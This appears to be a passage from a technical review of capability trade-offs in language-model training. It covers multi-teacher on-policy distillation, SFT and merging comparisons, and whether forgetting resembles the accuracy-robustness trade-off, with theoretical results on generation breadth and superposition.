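A developer can avoid mixing rewards altogether by training a separate specialist for each subject and then teaching their skills to one student. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi did this for a model with 309 billion weights, using multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD):

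1. Train a general model by SFT. This will be the student.
2. Train specialists in subjects such as mathematics, coding and web search, mostly by RL.
3. Give the student a question and let it write its own answer.
4. Send the answer to the specialist in that subject, which calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
5. Make tokens more likely where the specialist favours them more than the student does, and less likely where it favours them less.

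Each token's score is

log(specialist's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the score is log 3, or +1.10. If the student gave it 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.05, the score is −2.30. Xiaomi normally adds a reward for the whole answer, such as whether it is correct. Ordinary RL often has only that one reward for thousands of tokens, so the specialist's feedback is far more detailed. It also applies to the mistakes the student actually makes, which SFT on the specialist's answers would not cover.

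Xiaomi presents MOPD as a way to combine skills without the usual trade-offs. The next table gives half of its twelve results.

| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | none better | 54.1 |
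| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | none better | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve tests, which doesn't support the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. The student gained only 2.9 of the 9.2 points available on BrowseComp. Its creative writing score fell by 3.9 points as its mathematics and coding improved. Users had complained of a similar pattern in GPT-5.2.

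Other developers have adopted the method. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists into a model with 314 billion weights. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teacher models.

### Specialists teach more than their own subject

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) show in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that MOPD doesn't keep the subjects separate, even though it sends each question to one specialist teacher. They combined two small teachers. JustRL was better at mathematics, and Nemotron was much better at science and at following instructions.

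Li and colleagues first had JustRL teach mathematics and Nemotron teach the rest. As they raised JustRL's share of the questions from one half to 25 in 27, the student's scores in science, programming and instruction following all fell towards JustRL's own. When they swapped the teachers, the same three scores rose as they gave the student more mathematics questions, because Nemotron, the teacher that was good at science, now taught mathematics. They call this a see-saw, since changing the mixture of teachers raises some capabilities and lowers others.

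The trade-off was weaker in mathematics. When JustRL taught mathematics, the student's average score on two hard tests stayed between 25.1% and 27.1% across five mixtures. At equal shares, the average was 26.3% with JustRL teaching mathematics and 22.0% with the teachers' roles swapped. If both sets of runs started from the same student, the choice of mathematics teacher affected mathematics scores more than the mixture did. So the subject assigned to each teacher still has some influence, although Li and colleagues mainly emphasise each teacher's share.

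A teacher built from the same base model as the student usually brought the student close to its own level, even in subjects that the training questions didn't cover. A teacher built from a different base model mostly helped with the kind of question it taught. In one experiment, a student was trained with both a mathematics teacher built from a different base model and a science teacher that shared the student's base model and was also strong at mathematics. Giving the mathematics teacher more questions made the student worse on all four mathematics tests.

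External teachers can also make training unstable. *MOPD* (2026) reports that training with one version of the method collapsed after about 18 steps when the mathematics teacher was external. The student scored under 1% on AIME 2025, compared with 51% under a teacher of the same origin. The student's instruction-following score fell much less, from about 94% to 89%.

A developer should therefore test each specialist outside its subject before using it as a teacher. A coding specialist that has become a poor writer may pass that weakness on to the student, even if it only grades the student's code. This might have happened to MiMo-V2-Flash's creative writing, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm it.

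*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found a different cause of imbalance, which is easier to fix. The team trained three specialists from a model with 3 billion weights and measured how much of the specialists' combined improvement a single student could recover. Plain MOPD recovered 35.6%, and instruction following suffered most. Instruction-following questions made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because their answers were short. Training summed the loss over tokens, so these questions had little influence. To give them 20.3% of the weight, each of their tokens would have to count about 25 times as much as a token from any other prompt.

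Gao and colleagues rebalanced the tokens, shifted weight during training to subjects in which the student still lagged, and recalculated the student's probabilities before every step. Recovery rose to 83.4%, though this figure comes from a single student model. They found that disagreement between the teachers was unlikely to be the main problem. That doesn't contradict the see-saw, because Li and colleagues' formula averages over the tokens within each answer, so long answers shouldn't count for more than short ones. Both effects can occur, and fixing the token balance may leave the see-saw in place.

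### Is it worth using the student's own answers?

MOPD takes a lot of computation because the student writes new answers throughout training and the specialists score them. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, asked whether plain SFT could do the same job. They collected the specialists' answers once, kept the successful ones, and trained the student to imitate them. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on two combinations of subjects. The first was mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the second was three tasks that take many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website.

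SFT and MOPD recovered nearly the same share of the specialists' gains. For the largest model, MOPD used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours (hours of computing on one specialised chip) as SFT on the first combination and 23.1 times as many on the second. These figures exclude the work of collecting the specialists' answers, which SFT does once and can reuse across many training runs.

SFT's results depended heavily on careful preparation. The choice of learning rate alone changed its validation score by up to 11.3 points, and discarding unsuccessful answers raised its recovery by about 7 points. Xie and colleagues then reran four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten SFT, and the advantage shrank in all of them. With the data from *Open-MOPD*, SFT scored 32.1 and the on-policy method 32.6, a gap of 0.5 points compared with the published 5.5. In three of the four reruns,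 they tuned on the same tests they reported, so those scores may be slightly too high.

The results differ when the teachers are larger than the student. The table shows results for a student with 1.7 billion weights, taught either by specialists of its own size or by specialists with 8 billion weights. Recovery is the share of the specialists' gains that the student achieved, and the last column is the average change, in points, on tests outside the specialists' subjects.

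| Subjects | Method | Teacher size | Recovery | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, instructions, databases | SFT | 1.7 billion | 94.7% | −6.3 |
| Mathematics, instructions, databases | SFT | 8 billion | 92.5% | −9.2 |
| Mathematics, instructions, databases | MOPD | 1.7 billion | 96.9% | −6.1 |
| Mathematics, instructions, databases | MOPD | 8 billion | 77.4% | −2.3 |
| Three many-step tasks | SFT | 1.7 billion | 98.3% | −5.4 |
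| Three many-step tasks | SFT | 8 billion | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| Three many-step tasks | MOPD | 1.7 billion | 96.8% | −2.1 |
| Three many-step tasks | MOPD | 8 billion | 73.3% | −3.3 |

With the larger teachers, SFT produced greater gains in the new skills but did much more damage to other capabilities. The percentages for the two teacher sizes aren't directly comparable because each is relative to the gains of teachers of that size.

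SFT might have done less damage with other settings. Xie and colleagues chose the version of each model that scored highest on the new skills, a practice Joshi and colleagues warn against. A lower learning rate might have avoided part of the 14.8-point loss with only slightly less recovery, but nobody seems to have tried it with these teachers.

### Which remedies move the frontier?

Xie and colleagues also tested alternatives to MOPD and SFT. Soft distillation uses the specialists' recorded answers but teaches the student the probability of every possible next token. Weight merging adds the specialists' weight changes together without further training. Mixed RL trains one model on all the subjects from the start. These are the averages over the four models and both combinations of subjects, with teachers of the student's own size.

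| Method | Recovery | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed RL | 98.6% | −1.1 |
| MOPD | 97.4% | −2.5 |
| SFT | 97.0% | −3.6 |
| Soft distillation | 97.0% | −4.0 |
| Weight merging | 92.3% | −2.7 |

Mixed RL is ahead on both measures, which counts against the idea that a developer needs separate specialists to avoid conflict. The main advantage of specialists may be that a team can improve the one for mathematics without retuning everything else. But the ranking doesn't hold across studies. Cai and colleagues found that mixed RL fell well short of specialists, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment it recovered 49.3% of the available gain, compared with 71.7% for a simple form of weight merging. Merging is worth trying because it takes only minutes of ordinary computing, although in Xie and colleagues' tests it worked less well for the smallest model and for specialists whose skills overlapped.

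LoRA's rank, the share of trained weights in a merged model and the mixture of teachers in MOPD mainly move a model along the trade-off between the trained capability and the others. A lower learning rate does too, but the improvement can be large because many published settings were far from the best available. Tuning the learning rate should come first, since every other remedy needs to be compared with a well-tuned baseline. MOPD hasn't been shown to improve on the trade-off that well-tuned SFT achieves when teacher and student are the same size. Its average advantage of 1.1 points elsewhere is small and varies between models.

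Replay and gradient surgery are more promising in principle, because they use information about the capabilities that training might damage. Gradient surgery improved both maths and chat for Qwen with almost no downside, and RECAP reportedly improved both reasoning and retention. Both results come from the methods' inventors and from small models. Cai and colleagues took many of their training settings from earlier work, so surgery's advantage over simple mixing might also shrink if mixing were tuned as carefully as Xie and colleagues tuned SFT.

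A remedy that improves the trade-off on average can still make one capability worse. With MOPD, MiMo-V2-Flash's average over the twelve tests rose from 71.1 to 74.0, but its creative writing got worse. A developer who needs good prose should plot writing scores separately instead of including them in the average.

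## Is this the accuracy-robustness trade-off again?

Plotting a language model's new skill against its older ones gives a curve much like the one TRADES reported on CIFAR-10, where a larger β raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy. The similarity proves little by itself, because any two things that compete for a limited resource produce such a curve. The table compares the two kinds of performance loss on five points.

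| | Accuracy lost to robustness | Capabilities lost to further training |
|---|---|---|
| What is held fixed? | The task, the pictures and their labels | The older tasks and the starting model |
| Has anyone proved a limit? | Yes, for every classifier on some artificial problems, but not on photographs | Not for tasks that a model can tell apart from the prompt |
| Do more data or a larger model help? | Larger networks and extra unlabelled pictures do; evidence on labelled pictures is mixed | Suitable old material helps; larger models are not reliably safer |
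| Can later training reverse it? | Probably, but at the expense of robustness | Often, at least in part |
| Which test reveals it? | Ordinary accuracy, next to accuracy under attack | A test of the particular capability that declined |

Standard and robust accuracy measure the same task, and robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. A model's mathematics and writing scores are not related in this way.

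The losses also differ in whether the model ever had the ability. Most studies train the robust classifier and the ordinary one separately, so the robust one never had the accuracy it is supposed to have lost. A language model that forgets once had the ability, and its weights may still hold much of it. That would explain why brief retraining often restores the ability, as it did for the collapsed model of Raj and colleagues. Ordinary training would probably raise a robust classifier's standard accuracy too, but it doesn't optimise for robustness, so the robustness would probably decline.

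### What a proof of conflict can cover

A proof may apply to every possible model, to every model of a given size, or only to one training method.

No model can avoid a conflict when identical inputs need different answers. Suppose that locked-out owners and burglars send a chatbot the same question about opening a lock. If it helps with 70% of these requests, it helps 70% of the owners and refuses only 30% of the burglars. No model, however large, can help more of the owners without refusing fewer of the burglars. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues has the same basis, because an attacked input in their artificial problem looks just like an unaltered input from the other class. Some of the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones may be of this kind. More context removes it only if it distinguishes the owners from the burglars.

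Mathematics and prose differ from accuracy and robustness because the prompt normally shows which one the user wants. A developer could keep the old model for prose, use the newly trained one for mathematics, and add a program that selects a model for each prompt. If the program selects correctly, the combined system does each task as well as the better model for that task, so no theorem can rule out a model that is excellent at both. However, the combined system avoids the trade-off by using about twice the storage.

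Some conflict is eventually unavoidable in a model of fixed size. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits, and it can't store more than that in unrelated facts. Once it is full, it has to lose one fact to gain another. This count doesn't show how close current models are to being full, or whether this limit caused any measured loss.

Other limits apply only to particular methods. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits for two ways of fine-tuning a model while trying to keep it safe, but another method might do better. Chen, Zhu and Wang argue that the usual SFT loss can't prevent damage to general capabilities by itself, because it supervises only the correct next word. They propose a different loss, so they don't treat this limit as applying to all models.

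### Valid text against varied text

The most general proofs about language generation concern a conflict between avoiding errors and covering everything that is correct. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models generation as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one in any order. After each string, the generator must produce a new one, and it is never told whether its answers are right. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the secret language.

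Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the secret language is impossible for most interesting lists. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and produces strings from the last one it has reached. The secret language eventually joins the chain, and every later candidate is a subset of it, so the output then stays within the language. But the subsets may keep shrinking, and the algorithm may then use only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator must give up breadth in this way.

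Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered that it usually must. In their version the examples arrive at random. They prove that if the list doesn't allow identification, no generator from a large class can both stop producing invalid strings and remain able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. The class includes any program that writes one token at a time, however much computation it does for each token. Kalavasis and colleagues report that later work, both their own and that of Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, extended the result beyond this class.

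A small example, adapted from one Kleinberg and Mullainathan use to argue against identification, shows where the conflict comes from. The strings are integers, and the candidates are "all integers", "0 and upwards", "−1 and upwards", "−2 and upwards", and so on.

1. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The secret language may be "0 and upwards", so a generator that achieves both goals must at some point be able to produce all the remaining numbers above 0 and no negative ones.
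2. At that point the adversary reveals −1 and carries on upwards. The generator must now settle on "−1 and upwards".
3. The adversary reveals −2, and repeats the trick for ever.

In the end the adversary had revealed every whole number, so the secret language was "all whole numbers". But the generator kept returning to a range that left out nearly all the negative numbers. If it had included them from the start, it would have made errors whenever the secret language was narrower.

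### Conditions that lift the limit

Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict. If the adversary must also reveal every string outside the secret language, and label each string as valid or invalid, the generator can use the first candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far. A label eventually contradicts each wrong candidate listed before the right one, so the generator settles on the right one. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that post-training with human feedback may matter because it supplies such negative examples. But real feedback covers only a tiny part of what a model could get wrong, and the people giving it make mistakes.

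Kalavasis and colleagues show that the impossibility remains even if the generator may omit any finite number of valid strings, provided its range eventually stops changing. A looser definition of breadth helps. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recall their earlier proof that if someone ranks the strings by importance, one generator can always avoid errors in the long run and still cover half of the ranking. Half is the most it can guarantee, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. For a generator that produces nine strings for each one revealed, the benchmark is 90%.

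Tolerating occasional errors helps when important strings have to come early. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) give each string a deadline based on its rank. They prove that for some lists, a generator that eventually stops making errors covers almost none of the ranking on time. A generator whose share of errors only has to shrink towards zero can cover half, as long as the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. If the i-th string has a deadline of i² steps, for example, the share of errors has to shrink more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every combination of error rate and breadth, there is a list for which exactly that combination is achievable and nothing stricter is.

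The result closest to a conflict between capabilities concerns a stricter kind of breadth. Kleinberg and Wei place the strings in a space, as language models do when they represent text as lists of numbers, and require the generator to cover a fair share of every large region. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) had shown that for some lists, every generator that stops making errors leaves arbitrarily large regions almost empty. Kleinberg and Wei now prove that in one dimension, a single generator can do as well as possible for every candidate language at once. In two or more dimensions, this is sometimes impossible. A generator that does best if the secret language is A must then do worse if it is B, so the designer has to decide which language matters more.

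This limit holds even with unlimited computing power, but only if the generator isn't told which language it must produce. A user who asks for a proof or a poem gives the model that information.

### How far this is from a real model

The theorems describe what happens after unlimited examples and give no figure for the breadth a model loses at a given amount of training. They also count a string towards a model's breadth if the model can produce it at all, however rarely. A standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens, it can produce any string, valid or not. Under the definition of Kalavasis and colleagues, it therefore has full breadth and always hallucinates. Users care about how much probability goes to invalid text, which the theorem doesn't measure. Ganju and colleagues themselves call the prediction of inevitable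 collapse "perhaps increasingly out of step with empirical reality".

More importantly, nothing in the game resembles forgetting, because the generator keeps every example it has seen and no later task overwrites an earlier one. The theorems make it plausible that a model which learns only from correct text must either make errors or produce a narrow range of outputs, but they don't predict that training on mathematics will damage instruction following.

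### Adversarial examples as superposition

The two kinds of loss might share a mechanism even if proofs don't connect them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that classifiers are fragile because their features overlap. An adversary can nudge many features that each overlap slightly with a target feature, and the small effects add up. If overlap also lets training on one task worsen performance on another, fragility and forgetting would have a common cause.

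Gorton and Lewis tested the part about fragility. They built small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and try to reconstruct them, and they increased superposition by making the features rarer. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip where features shared a dimension in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition at the same level of rarity, and the average overlap in a non-robust network was about twice that in a robust one. In these small networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

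They could not adjust superposition in a realistic network, so they took versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the classifier's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust classifiers, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated more features than unaltered ones, with an average of 351 against 126 in the last group of layers. Pictures altered by a simpler, one-step attack activated only 128.

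Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would lower the autoencoder's error, but Tsipras and colleagues' account suggests one. If adversarial training makes a classifier drop fragile patterns, the autoencoder has fewer features to rebuild. Superposition would then fall because of robust training, without having caused the fragility.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made sharper predictions. In a small network that picks the class with the most evidence, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps alone. A standard search found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated one, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the overlap disappeared and all 1,000 attacks failed.

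Stevinson and colleagues then trained larger image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the answer. With only 2 numbers in that layer, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack well (a correlation of 0.89). With 10 numbers, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network fragile but isn't necessary.

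Gorton and Lewis suggest that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is "fundamental and unavoidable", because a robust network would have to give up the extra features that overlap lets it represent. The wider network that resisted every attack shows that the trade-off is unavoidable only at a fixed size. Neither study trained a network on a second task, so their evidence supports only the adversarial half of the proposed link.

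### Does overlap also cause forgetting?

*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* tested this more directly, again in a small artificial setting, by training a network on a sequence of tasks while replaying some old examples. Each task was built from its own known features. Features faded fastest when they were both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features mostly survived, even with a lot of overlap. So overlap can contribute to forgetting, but a network with more of it won't necessarily forget more. The experiment measured how strongly the network represented each feature, which isn't the same as whether it could still do the task.

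The theories behind the two halves are also hard to reconcile. Chen, Zhu and Wang's account of forgetting depends on features merging when they repeatedly occur together. But when Stevinson and colleagues made the inputs of two classes occur together, their network placed the two classes' directions at right angles instead of merging them. The task may explain the difference. Stevinson and colleagues' network had to judge which class had more evidence, so it needed to keep the two apart, whereas Chen, Zhu and Wang assume that the features always appear at equal strength. If so, narrow fine-tuning would merge features only when the new task never requires the model to distinguish them.

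### One phenomenon, or only the same shape?

The argument for treating the two trade-offs as one phenomenon is that networks have limited capacity. A network stores more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature also changes others in proportion to their overlap, whether the change comes from an altered image or a training step. Under adversarial training, the network reduces this overlap and keeps fewer features. Under narrow fine-tuning, it merges features that the new task doesn't need to separate. In both cases it loses distinctions it used to make, and a larger network would lose fewer.

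The two trade-offs also seem similar in that both may involve conflicting gradients. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) examines conflict between the gradients for unaltered and attacked pictures, much as Cai and colleagues did for mathematics and chat. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports that with one simple training loss, around 50% of a classifier's parameters show such conflict. But unrelated gradients would conflict about as often, so this figure alone isn't evidence of a real conflict.

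The case against treating these as the same trade-off is stronger. On the superposition account, robust training lowers accuracy by reducing the overlap between features, while fine-tuning damages capabilities by increasing the overlap between certain features. Adversarial attacks also work by activating combinations of features that almost never occur in natural inputs, whereas forgetting shows up on ordinary questions. And overlap alone can't explain why SFT did broad damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment but RL didn't. The source of the training answers might explain the difference, but it has no obvious counterpart in adversarial training.

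The two losses therefore probably have little in common beyond limited capacity, but this could be tested directly. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers whose narrow layer held between 20 and 100 numbers. As the layer widened, average overlap between classes fell from 0.16 to 0.06, while standard accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%. Someone could train all of these classifiers on the same new task and measure how much each one forgets. If overlap is the common cause, the classifiers that are easiest to attack should also forget the most.
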